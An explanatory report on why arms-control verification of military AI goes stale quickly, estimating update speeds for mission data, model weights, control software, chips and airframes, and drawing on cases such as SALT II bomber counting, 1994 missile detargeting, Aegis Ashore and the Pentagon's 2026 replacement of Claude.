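# Keeping Verification of Military AI Current Under Rapid Software Updates and Retraining

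## Why a verified software state can expire

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state's forces match what it has declared or agreed to. Rival states have done this for decades with missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Weapons that use artificial intelligence are harder to verify because much of what they can do depends on software. Their owner can replace software within minutes and retrain an AI model within days, so an inspector's accurate description of such a weapon can be out of date the next day.

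Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, distinguishes monitoring, the collection of relevant information, from verification, a judgement about compliance that political leaders make. In a wider sense, verification includes both. Computer scientists, however, use the word to mean showing that a program behaves as its designers expect.

An inspection produces a verified snapshot, which is whatever the inspection has confirmed about a system at one moment. That snapshot can serve as a baseline, the recorded state against which inspectors compare later checks. Most of the difficulty in verifying software arises during the inspection interval, the time between one check of a system and the next.

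### The Nitze standard

No inspection scheme finds every violation, so negotiators need a standard for what is good enough. The usual one goes back to Paul Nitze, who led the US delegation when talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles opened in 1981. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) applies it to AI. Under this standard, if one side exceeds a treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the other must be able to detect this in time to respond effectively and deny the violator the benefit. Trivial breaches can go undetected, but detecting a serious one too late to respond is not enough, however certain the detection.

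The timing condition fits on one line. Suppose a state makes a forbidden change on day 0 and can exploit it from day E. Its rival detects the change on day D and then needs R days to respond, perhaps by dispersing aircraft or fielding a countermeasure. The standard holds only if

D + R ≤ E.

The warning time, E − D, is the time between detecting a change and the rival being able to exploit it. It has to be at least R, the response time. A larger E gives inspectors more time to detect a violation. If a violation takes two years to become useful and the response takes six months, detection can take up to eighteen months. But an annual visit will almost certainly detect a violation too late if it becomes useful in two days.

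E was large in Nitze's case. In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their intermediate-range missiles. A week later Nitze defended its inspection rules in an address reproduced in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). American inspectors could count the Soviet missiles, watch their destruction and return to former bases at short notice. They would also monitor the plant that had assembled the SS-20, the missile that had started the dispute. Nitze conceded that the Soviets might still hide a missile. But he argued that they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the Americans noticing, and that the missiles would not be a significant force without such support.

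Not everyone in Washington accepted this. A newspaper report in the same file describes a Pentagon argument in early 1988 over whether the treaty left room for a covert force beyond the 650 SS-20s that Moscow had declared. Missile counts were therefore open to dispute too, although the number in dispute was at least fairly stable.

Nitze's address also mentions the parallel talks on strategic weapons, where negotiators had to count the cruise missiles on heavy bombers even though a bomber's load can change readily. They agreed to credit each type of bomber with a fixed number of missiles, regardless of what a given aircraft carried. The count then depended on the number of bombers of each type, which changes more slowly. It is much less clear that AI weapons have a slow-changing quantity that could be counted instead.

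### What there is to change

Lethal autonomous weapon systems are the most contentious class of AI-enabled weapons. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a UN expert group, provisionally characterises such a system as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. AI-enabled weapons also include systems where AI only steers, or only suggests targets to a person who decides. The word "combination" fits these systems too. A military drone, as Mittelsteadt points out, is a set of subsystems (sensors, communications, navigation, targeting, firing and so on), and any of them may or may not run AI.

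Imagine a drone that finds and attacks armoured vehicles. Its hardware is the airframe, cameras, radio, processors and warhead. Its control software is conventional code that flies the aircraft and enforces rules, such as keeping the weapon locked until an operator confirms the target. Its model weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how its AI model behaves, including which shapes in the camera image it classifies as tanks. Its mission data are the maps, boundaries and target lists the crew loads for each mission.

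Changing the hardware takes parts and a workshop and often leaves visible signs, but all other changes arrive as files. A patch to the control software could remove the confirmation rule, and new mission data could widen the area in which the drone hunts. Retraining changes the weights through further training, perhaps on pictures of a new kind of camouflage, and fine-tuning is a small form of retraining that takes little computing. The owner can also replace the weights without retraining, using a set that engineers prepared elsewhere, possibly long before the inspection. All these changes pass through the update channel, which means every route by which new software, weights or data reach the weapon, including radio links and memory cards carried by technicians.

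Replacement models can also come from outside the military. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines foundation models, large AI models that developers train on vast datasets and then fine-tune for particular uses. Fine-tuning often continues after deployment, and moving such a model from civilian to military work is cheap. In Hickey's example, an army could adapt a model fine-tuned for commercial logistics to its own supply chain.

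Inspectors may be unable to tell what software does even when they can open its files. Mittelsteadt warns that machine learning can produce software that even the most talented engineers cannot decipher. An inspector might establish that a drone holds exactly the same weights as last month, for example by comparing hashes (short codes computed from a file that change if any bit of it changes, and that do not reveal the file), and still know rather little about how the drone would behave in combat. A new file may also make no practical difference. Verifiers want to catch material changes, which are large enough to alter what the agreement covers or the military balance. Deleting the confirmation rule might take one line of code and would probably be material. Correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen would also produce a new hash, but it would not be material.

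### After the inspectors leave

As *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) observes, a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one from the outside. Its sensors may be visible, but its algorithm is not. If only software separates the permitted weapon from the forbidden one, a state could update that software after the inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile or enrichment plant. It could also send the same file to every weapon of that type.

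This removes most of what Nitze relied on. A hidden missile force needs bases and trained crews, but hidden weights can be stored on a disk, and crews may need no new training if the operator's controls stay the same. E shrinks from years to roughly the time needed to install and trust an update.

Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021 that inspections "only offer certainty in the very short term". Immediately after a weapon passes, its owner could alter the code to add an AI or give one control of a function that the rules reserve for people. He still sees some value in inspections, because a would-be violator who cannot judge the odds of discovery may hold back. But he wants to pair them with what he calls sustained verification, tools that help show whether a system has stayed compliant since the last inspection.

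That year, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was blunter in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report. It saw no feasible technical way for states to show one another whether a weapon is autonomous, or that it lacks some capability. Foreign inspectors would need access to the underlying code at short notice, which states were unlikely to grant because it would endanger the weapons' security. The commission therefore called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". It still thought that future binding limits would probably require verification, and it urged the US government to work on it. Among other things, it suggested that weapons keep authenticatable records of their operation, which inspectors could spot-check if they suspected a breach.

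The commission's objection is mainly about secrecy, while Mittelsteadt's is about time. Solving the secrecy problem would not solve his, because a state could disclose all of its code and change it the next day. Mittelsteadt also disputes part of the commission's premise. He thinks inspectors could examine only the drone's critical subsystems, such as weapon release, without seeing the rest. This is a design proposal, though, and he admits that many existing weapons may be too interconnected to divide up this way.

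Five years on, AI still has no counterpart to the physical measurements that nuclear verification relies on. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of the INF Treaty, under which inspectors could tell the banned SS-20 from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons. They judge that research that tries to reverse-engineer what a neural network computes has not produced evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive. Their position paper calls for more such research, so a pessimistic account of the present supports its case, but that account agrees with the earlier assessments.

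Nitze's argument still has some force, because a commander may not want to go to war with software that nobody has tried in the field, and a rival can watch for field trials. American policy, as the NSCAI described it, required additional testing whenever a revision altered the operating state of an autonomous weapon. So the Pentagon's own testers also treated their results as valid only until the next such revision. How much delay this testing adds depends on the country and how rushed it is.

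### Routine updates and deliberate changes

An inspector's record of a drone's software can go out of date without anyone breaking an agreement. The owner might fix a bug, load new maps, or retrain the targeting model because enemy crews have started draping their tanks in netting. Such routine updates tend to come at intervals a verifier can estimate, and the owner has no special reason to hide them beyond ordinary military secrecy. Advance notice of updates and a new baseline record afterward would solve much of this problem.

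A country that intends to cheat can show inspectors a compliant version of the software, install another after they leave, and perhaps restore the first before the next visit. Past update rates are a poor guide to when this will happen, since software that has not changed for a year can change the night after an inspection. A fixed inspection schedule adds to the problem because the country knows how long it has before inspectors return. Surprise visits help, as does monitoring that continues between inspections. One form of such monitoring is remote attestation, in which a device responds to a remote request with an authenticated report of the software it holds.

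In practice, the two kinds of change are hard to separate. If a fleet receives new files every week, one more file attracts little attention, and officials who get an alert for every patch will stop reading the alerts. Lamberth and Scharre worry about the opposite error, a false alarm. A state might improve its software just before a conflict for permitted reasons, trigger an alert, and lead its rivals to assume that it has broken the agreement. Armed forces have the most reason to update at that point, when their rivals have the least patience for explanations. A change can also be material without being intended, since retraining for a permitted purpose could push a weapon over a treaty limit.

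### Where diplomacy stands

No agreement in force provides for verifying the software of military AI. Even the nuclear precedent has weakened, since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. The main multilateral talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to extend their discussions for two more years. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they undertook to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. The opponents of binding rules include states whose software a rival would most want to check. Around 100 countries had wanted such rules,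 and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

Two rivals could still reach their own agreement without waiting for the talks in Geneva. They would have to decide how often to inspect each other, given how quickly the software changes. They would also need to know whether either can monitor the other's update channels well enough to notice a material change between inspections. Even if they settled both questions, they would need to determine whether a verified state lasts long enough to be relied on for deterrence, which depends on convincing a rival that it would lose more than it gained by attacking.

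## How quickly military AI changes in practice

Two rivals need to know how fast each other's weapons change before they can decide how often to inspect them. A single figure for a whole weapon would mislead them, because its parts change at very different speeds. For the F-35, an American stealth fighter, for example, the US Air Force wants to be able to update data on enemy radars and jammers within hours. Recent versions of the jet's main software have taken at least thirteen months to get from their first test flight to the squadrons. The jet's new computers are about three years late, and the Pentagon plans for a life cycle of 77 years.

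An estimate therefore has to go layer by layer: configuration and mission data, model weights, control software, onboard chips, and the airframe. For any layer, the time from the start of work to a usable change is roughly

T = build + test + distribute + learn,

where "test" includes official authorisation and "learn" is the time crews need before they can rely on the change. A routine update goes through all four stages, but a change prepared before an inspection needs only distribution and some learning afterwards. Each layer therefore needs two numbers: the usual time for a routine update, and the shortest time for a prepared change.

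### Configuration and mission data

The F-35's mission data files help its sensors tell friend from foe by their electromagnetic signatures and contain the latest information on enemy jamming. The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing reprograms these files. Its commander, Colonel Larry Fenner, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* that reprogramming used to happen perhaps once or twice a year.

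During the Cold War, responding to a new enemy signal could take weeks to months, because the signal had to be sent to a laboratory and the fix sent back. Forces now need to respond in days or even hours, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). Colonel Josh Koslov, an earlier commander of the Spectrum Warfare Wing, wanted it to go from noticing a change to deploying a fix in three hours, a goal he called a "moonshot" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Slashed EW Update Time From Weeks to Hours*. The wing practised this in an exercise that its parent organisation, Air Combat Command, described as a test of wartime reprogramming. Koslov told C4ISRNET that more than half of the 70 electronic warfare systems his wing handles met the three-hour goal.

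The three-hour figure is a commander's assessment of his own unit, but it is at least a claim about what the unit has already done. It measures how fast the wing can send an update, and a unit that can send one in three hours may still do so only twice a year. An inspector worried about cheating should use the three-hour figure, but one planning for routine updates needs a count of those that units actually receive.

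Crews can also change what a system does without receiving any new data. In September 2025 Robin Radar (2025), which makes drone-detection radars, announced a software update that lets an existing radar switch between ranges of 5 and 12 kilometres in minutes, with no new hardware. The company based the update on feedback from Ukrainian operators facing Shahed attack drones. A Shahed flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 5 kilometres in 100 seconds and 12 kilometres in four minutes, so the longer range gives defenders more than twice as long to react. These are a manufacturer's figures, and the company describes the development time only as a "record". Once the update is installed, crews can switch modes within minutes without receiving another file. An inspector who recorded only that the radar was set to 5 kilometres would therefore miss that it could already operate at 12.

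### Model weights

Retraining is probably fastest where the model is small. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that they will run on cheap chips aboard drones. Engineers can retrain such models quickly as the enemy improves its camouflage and decoys, sometimes with footage from their own company's battlefield operations. The think-tank study is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, but its key findings don't state how many days retraining takes. Days to weeks is a fair inference for models of this size, though it is not a measured update cycle.

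In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones and built nearly 2 million drones in all, so about half of one per cent were AI-enhanced. Many small drones also fly only once, so new model weights can reach the front in the next batch without anyone updating the drones already there. A rival that watched only for updates to fielded drones would miss the change.

Large commercial models have to pass through many more offices. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon has called itself since late 2025, set out its ambitions for them in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a delivery schedule that would put the latest models into use within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. He wanted feedback from operators "within days not years" and updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One project in the memo aims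 to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours. These are all targets, and the memo contains no record of anyone meeting them.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), by a US Navy officer, finds that all three services it examined routinely need three to six months or more to authorise software for their networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, as saying that the leading AI model changes every month, "maybe every week". If a new model took the lead each month, three to six newer ones would be on the market by the time the Pentagon had authorised the first.

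To close this gap, the memo sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute, including some on testing and certification. Courtney objects that the board deals with obstacles case by case after they arise, and that the services still have no standing way to accept a model that another service has already cleared. His paper dates from April 2026 and describes the first months of the policy, so authorisation may have sped up since.

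### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The best-dated case of a military replacing one supplier's model with another's began around the end of February 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, wanted its contract to restrict Claude's use for mass surveillance of US citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose and designated the company a supply chain risk. Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out.

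Claude had spread quickly. Anthropic had won its $200 million defence contract only in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified networks. Forecasts of how long its removal would take varied widely. Before the designation, sources in the news report *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* thought the military might wait three months or longer for an equally powerful tool on those networks. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the models and recheck that the replacements worked as expected. In Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026), users inside the Pentagon estimated that removal would take up to 18 months.

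It took about seven months. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven, a system the military uses to analyse intelligence data, had moved "months ago". By 5 October, more than a month after the deadline, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). But the BBC's sources, who included contractors and former military personnel, said that Claude had still been in active use for data analysis the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026). They may have been describing the last tenth of the work, or Maven may have moved later than Michael suggested. Even though this was a public order in an open society and reporters followed it closely, outsiders still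 cannot say with confidence which model a particular system was running in a given month.

The next swap will probably take less than seven months. This time the Pentagon was removing a supplier from many systems at once, and Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. It now keeps several, and moving a task between two models that both have authorisation and working data connections could take days or less. The memo's demand for modular designs, in which outside firms can replace a component without the original contractor's help, could also speed up swaps. But the systems involved this time were mostly for analysis and office work, and a model that steers a weapon would presumably need more testing than one that summarises intelligence reports.

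A new model does not always bring a material change. Michael said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's model, Grok, much faster, but he was a party to the dispute. An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the military's general-purpose AI platform, where users could not build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) or connect the models to their inboxes. If the Pentagon lifted those restrictions, the models might be able to do much more for it without any change to their weights.

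### Control software

The F-35 has unusually good public records of how long a weapon's main software takes to test and release. *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of the annual report from the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E), compares how long the last three versions for the older jets took to get from the first development test flight to release to the squadrons.

| Version | Planned time | Actual time | Test builds planned | Test builds needed |
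|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 8 months | 13 months | 4 | 7 |
| 30R07 | 13 months | 13 months | 3 | 8 |
| 30R08 | 15 months | more than 45 months | 3 | at least 13 |

The third version had still not reached the squadrons at the end of September 2025, so 45 months is a lower bound. With it included, F-35 software takes at least two years on average. Counting only finished projects would leave it out and understate the average as thirteen months.

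The same figures show why the number of updates is a poor measure of material change. From August 2020 to September 2025 the programme produced at least 28 builds, about one every two months, but fielded only two versions. DOT&E concluded that, overall, the older jets' capability had not improved significantly, and that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal year 2025. Some builds made the software worse. Testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08 that year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

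An update can remove capabilities on purpose. When the software for the F-35's new computers proved unstable, the programme shipped a cut-down version with some combat functions disabled so it could keep delivering jets. By the end of September 2025 it had delivered 158 aircraft with the new computers, none of them fit for combat. A rival who counted airframes would have overestimated the force. Later software is supposed to restore the missing functions, which would be a material change to jets that look the same from the outside.

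A country could still install a prepared patch in an afternoon. Deleting the confirmation rule in the earlier drone example, for instance, would not require a four-year test programme. But skipping tests on a complicated aircraft is risky. DOT&E warns that unstable F-35 software can force a pilot to reset the mission systems in flight, which could have severe consequences in combat. A government would accept that risk across its whole fleet only if it strongly wanted the forbidden function.

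### Chips and airframes

Technology Refresh 3, the package containing the F-35's new processors, memory and displays, was due to support combat-capable deliveries in 2023. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, now expected those deliveries in 2026. The main processor's design was immature, its supplier delivered it late and with faults, and then the software did not start reliably. The wider modernisation that depends on this hardware will finish in 2031 at the earliest, about five years late and with fewer capabilities than planned. *GAO Report*, a later Air & Space Forces Magazine article on the auditors' work, reported that the newer jets still could not fly in combat.

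Software updates cannot remove the limits an airframe imposes. The F-35's next radar needs a different bulkhead, the internal wall that holds the radar in place, and the current radar does not fit the new bulkhead. Manufacturers will therefore deliver some jets with ballast in the nose and no radar, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). An inspector who has examined such a jet can be fairly sure it will not have a working radar the next day.

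Small drone hardware changes too quickly to give inspectors a stable quantity to count. CSIS describes Ukrainian autonomy modules, which are compact chips with preinstalled software and sometimes a camera, that fit many types of drone and even gun turrets on ground vehicles. Fitting a drone with autonomous navigation raised its chance of hitting a target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so adding one module can be a material change. Crews can also turn the same airframe into a bomber, a reconnaissance drone or a radio relay by swapping what it carries. An enemy can copy a hardware design within weeks, although encrypted software takes longer.

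### From a finished update to a working force

Even after an update is authorised, some units may receive it later than others. The US Army runs everything from cloud systems at its bases to field devices with no network connection, and Courtney notes that each setting needs a separate assessment. The Department of the Air Force (2026) likewise plans for AI that works with little or no bandwidth, which suggests that some units will keep using old versions for a while. A verifier may therefore find several versions in service at once, and may learn little about other weapons from a snapshot of one.

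Crews also need time to adapt, and how much depends on the weapon. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Experienced pilots adapted less readily to an AI fighter pilot in a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* reports that they often overrode it too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. Crews may therefore need time to practice after an update that changes how a system fights, even if the controls stay the same.

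Testing time is the least dependable of these delays because a government in a hurry can cut it short. According to the Federation's policy memo, there is no consensus on how often to re-evaluate a deployed model, and the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks it can enforce.

### A range for each layer

The low end of each range in the table below applies to a change the owner has prepared in advance, and the high end to a routine change that goes through normal procedures. Small drones and large platforms have separate ranges where the evidence for them differs too much to combine.

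| Layer | Official target | Documented practice | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration and mission data | 3 hours for mission data (Air & Space Forces Magazine) | Minutes to switch an installed radar mode (Robin Radar); 3 hours or less for over half of 70 US systems (C4ISRNET) | Minutes to weeks |
| Model weights | 30 days from public release (Department of War) | 3 to 6 months or more for authorisation (Courtney); about 7 months to replace a supplier (hronika.info) | Small onboard models: hours to weeks. Large models on military networks: hours between authorised models, 3 to 7 months for a new one |
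| Control software | 8 to 15 months for F-35 versions (DOT&E) | 13 months to more than 45 months (DOT&E) | Hours for a prepared patch; 1 to 4 years for a fully tested fighter release |
| Onboard chips | 2023 for the F-35's new computers (GAO) | 2026 at the earliest (GAO); hardware designs copied within weeks in Ukraine (CSIS) | Small drones: days to fit a ready module, weeks for a new design. Fighters: several years |
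| Airframe | None comparable | 77-year planned life cycle for the F-35 (GAO); payload swaps on small drones (CSIS) | Small drones: hours for a new payload, weeks to months for a new design. Fighters: years for structural changes, decades for a new type |

The long F-35 times have the strongest evidence, because government testers and auditors recorded them and had no reason to make the programme look good. The ranges for small onboard models, and for prepared changes to weights and control software, are mostly inferences from how easily files move, but they matter most to a verifier who fears cheating.

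All these figures come from the United States, Ukraine and a company that supplies Ukraine. Applying them unchanged to China would be risky, because Chinese forces may authorise software faster or slower than American ones. An American negotiator could reasonably assume that the physical limits also apply to China, such as the need to redesign a fighter's structure for a new radar. The months that American offices take to approve a model reflect American rules, many of which the January memo is meant to abolish. Until dated Chinese cases are available for comparison, it is prudent to assume that a prepared change to Chinese weights or control software could also take only hours.

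## Choosing between hardware, software and recorded conduct

If a country can install a prepared change within hours, its rival may prefer to verify something other than software. The two could limit hardware, such as the number of armed drones or the processors inside them. They could also leave the drones' abilities unrestricted and check conduct instead, by asking for proof that a person ordered each attack. Inspectors can learn most about what a weapon will do from its software, but their findings may be out of date the same day. A count of large aircraft can stay accurate for months, but it does not show whether a person or a computer picks the targets. Records of past attacks stay accurate indefinitely, but inspectors can check them only after the attacks have happened.

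### Counting bombers under SALT II

Cold War negotiators faced a version of this choice, because a workshop could turn an ordinary bomber into a cruise-missile carrier. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, allowed each side a combined total of 2,400 strategic missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles. Within that total, a cap of 1,320 applied mainly to launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and to bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. Neither side had inspectors on the ground to tell the bombers apart. Under Article XV, each country verified with its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them (American Presidency Project, *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*).

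The bombers therefore needed features that a satellite could see. Negotiators called these "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicate whether an aircraft can perform a given mission. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979, copy from the Federation of American Scientists) counted any aircraft of a heavy-bomber type as a heavy bomber unless it had such a difference. The Soviet Union promised to alter 31 Myasishchev aircraft used as tankers so that they visibly could not do a bomber's job. The rule for distinguishing cruise-missile carriers from other existing heavy bombers was weaker, and accepted any externally observable difference, whether or not it affected the mission. A painted stripe could have met this rule but not the stronger one, which a tanker with no bomb bay would have met.

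The United States chose the "strakelet", a fairing where the front of the B-52's wing meets the fuselage. Without a visible difference, converting one B-52 would have made every aircraft of its type count as a cruise-missile carrier. On the B-52G, the strakelets also held larger air inlets that cooled the missile systems and others. The Air Force then planned to spend $35 million fitting them to 96 B-52Hs, which did not need the extra cooling. GAO's *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982) objected that the B-52H already looked different because of its larger engines, as the Soviets had recognised in the talks. The auditors thought a special marking might be enough if the aircraft needed any sign at all.

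Visible differences did not settle every argument. According to a negotiating history from Aerospace Corporation (2021), the two sides disagreed fundamentally in 1975 over how to treat cruise missiles and whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, was a heavy bomber. For the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine relative of a heavy bomber, negotiators wrote an exception that declared it a different type in its existing configuration.

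SALT II never entered into force, but the United States observed its limits for seven years. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that it openly broke one in November 1986, when its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles landed at a Texas base after the Air Force had modified it at another base in the state. Satellite findings about such a fleet stayed valid for about as long as a refit took, and each refit required bringing a very large aircraft into a workshop.

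Negotiators could treat drones in the same way if they wanted to limit weapons rather than autonomy. SALT II separated unarmed drones from cruise missiles by their external design and forbade converting long-range missiles into drones or the reverse. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since the 1980s, argues that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the best option for verification. Inspectors could look for bomb bays, machine guns and hard points, the fittings under a wing or fuselage that hold weapons. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann accepts that they will not give them up soon. If an agreement permits armed drones, inspectors can use hard points to count the drones able to attack, but not to determine whether a person or software decides to attack.

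### Looking for AI chips

Inspectors could look for evidence of autonomy in the drone's hardware by opening it and checking for AI chips, which are processors designed for the calculations that AI models perform. Mittelsteadt reasons that if the weapon-release subsystem has no AI chip and no connection to a part of the drone that might have one, AI probably does not control it. Inspectors could do much of this check by eye, and would learn fewer secrets than they would from reading code. Mittelsteadt recommends it as a "first pass" to pick out systems that need closer study.

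Ordinary processors can also run AI, though often more slowly. Mittelsteadt expects large drones to need special chips because they have to react quickly, but he thinks small ones may not. This caveat should be taken seriously because the Ukrainian companies train small models for cheap chips. He also notes that more efficient AI designs could let more systems manage without special chips. The inspectors' conclusion could then become wrong even if nobody has touched the drone, because engineers elsewhere have found a way to run target recognition on a processor that used to be too slow.

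Finding an AI chip in a drone may not show whether the drone complies with the agreement. The chip might be there for navigation, which the agreement may allow, but it could also run a targeting model. Inspectors would have to trace the chip's connections to the weapon. They would also have to recognise the chip, which could be difficult because AI chips come in many designs.

The result should stay valid for years on a fighter, but perhaps only for days on a small drone that accepts ready-made autonomy modules.

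### An agreement about a setting

Software checks can show things that hardware checks do not, such as whether a drone waits for an operator's confirmation before it fires, but the results hold only until someone changes the software. The United States and Russia once publicly committed to something just as easy to reverse.

On 14 January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their strategic nuclear missiles would no longer have targets (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, govinfo, 1994). The White House (1994) explained that a missile's computer could store several targets or sets of targets, and that crews would change the control settings. Trident and Peacekeeper missiles would hold no targeting information. The older Minuteman III needed a constant reference for its alignment, so crews would set it to an area of ocean. The White House had only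 Russia's assurance that its measures were comparable.

Neither side could check whether the other had detargeted its missiles. According to FAS's *Defense Department Report* (1994), the Pentagon's spokesperson, Kathleen deLaski, conceded that detargeting could not be "actively verified" and that crews could retarget the missiles "fairly quickly". FAS's *Mutual Detargeting* gives the time as seconds to minutes. Even if an inspector had read the setting in a silo, an officer could have changed it before the inspector left the site.

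DeLaski defended the measure as an important symbol of a better relationship. The Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* reported that supporters also saw a practical benefit, since a missile launched by accident would not reach a strategic target. Bruce Blair, a command and control specialist at the Brookings Institution, disputed this, claiming that Russian missiles would automatically return to their previous targets after an accidental launch. If Blair was right, a missile could have no target selected and still have the old one in its memory. A drone could likewise run permitted software while keeping a forbidden version in storage, so inspectors would need to know what it loads when it restarts.

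Analysts in Russia also doubted that anyone could verify the pledge. The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets* pointed out that missile crews would stay on 24-hour duty after the deadline, so neither government seems to have lowered its guard because of the pledge. Politicians were less careful than the analysts. In *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative*, Waller (1997) counted 147 occasions on which Clinton or senior officials said that no Russian missiles were aimed at the United States. Waller was a hostile witness testifying to Congress, but his chronology is awkward for Clinton. On 24 January 1995 Clinton told the nation that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children, two days after American television had shown the commander of Russia's missile forces explaining that he could retarget most of them within minutes.

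### The launch tubes in Romania

The Mk 41 is a set of vertical launch tubes from which US Navy ships fire both missile interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States also put Mk 41 tubes on land at its Aegis Ashore missile-defence site in Romania, and planned to do the same in Poland. By 2014 Russia was arguing that this would break the INF Treaty, which banned ground-based launchers for missiles like the Tomahawk. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that it was unclear whether the United States would modify the tubes so that they could not fire cruise missiles.

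Vladimir Putin made the Russian case in June 2016, when he claimed that the Americans could replace the interceptors with Tomahawks "in a matter of hours" and would need only to change the software (Kremlin, *Meeting with heads of international news agencies*, 2016). He said even the Romanians would not know, because they had no access.

Washington replied that the site, as built, could not fire Tomahawks. Pentagon official Brian McKeon acknowledged in the Atlantic Council's *Top Pentagon Official Disputes Russian Claims that Aegis Ashore Violates INF Treaty* that it might look a lot like the system on a cruiser, but said it lacked the necessary software, fire control hardware and support equipment. The State Department repeated this list in December 2017 and added that the land launcher differed from the ship version despite sharing some structural parts, according to Defense Mirror's *US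 Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty*. Some Americans were unconvinced, including Postol (2019), who argued in *Russia May Have Violated the INF Treaty* that crews could store and launch Tomahawks at the sites.

The American legal case rested on conduct. According to FAS's *Sunday's US Missile Launch, Explained*, a launcher broke the treaty only if it had fired a banned missile from the ground, and no Mk 41 had done so while the treaty was in force. In August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the Pentagon fired a Tomahawk more than 500 kilometres from a Mk 41 that appeared to be bolted to a trailer. A Pentagon spokesperson told Janes that this was not the same system as Aegis Ashore. The test showed how quickly the United States could combine an existing missile with an existing launcher on land, although it did not show that the Romanian site could fire a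 Tomahawk.

Both governments may have been right about the facts. The site may have lacked what it needed to fire Tomahawks, and the Americans may have been able to add it quickly. But Russia never had a way to check. The satellite images that worked for SALT II were little help because the differences Washington relied on were mostly inside the building.

Verification was possible if the two sides looked for missiles instead of software. In January 2022 Washington offered to discuss ways of confirming that there were no Tomahawks at either site, in return for similar access to two missile bases of its choosing in Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S., NATO Security Proposals*. WISH-TV's *Leaked text suggests possible US-Russia missile arrangement* reports that the leaked American text made the offer subject to consultation with NATO allies, especially Romania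 and Poland. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four weeks later. The FAS analysis had already questioned whether any amount of transparency would have satisfied Putin, whose main objection seemed to be to missile defences in Europe as such.

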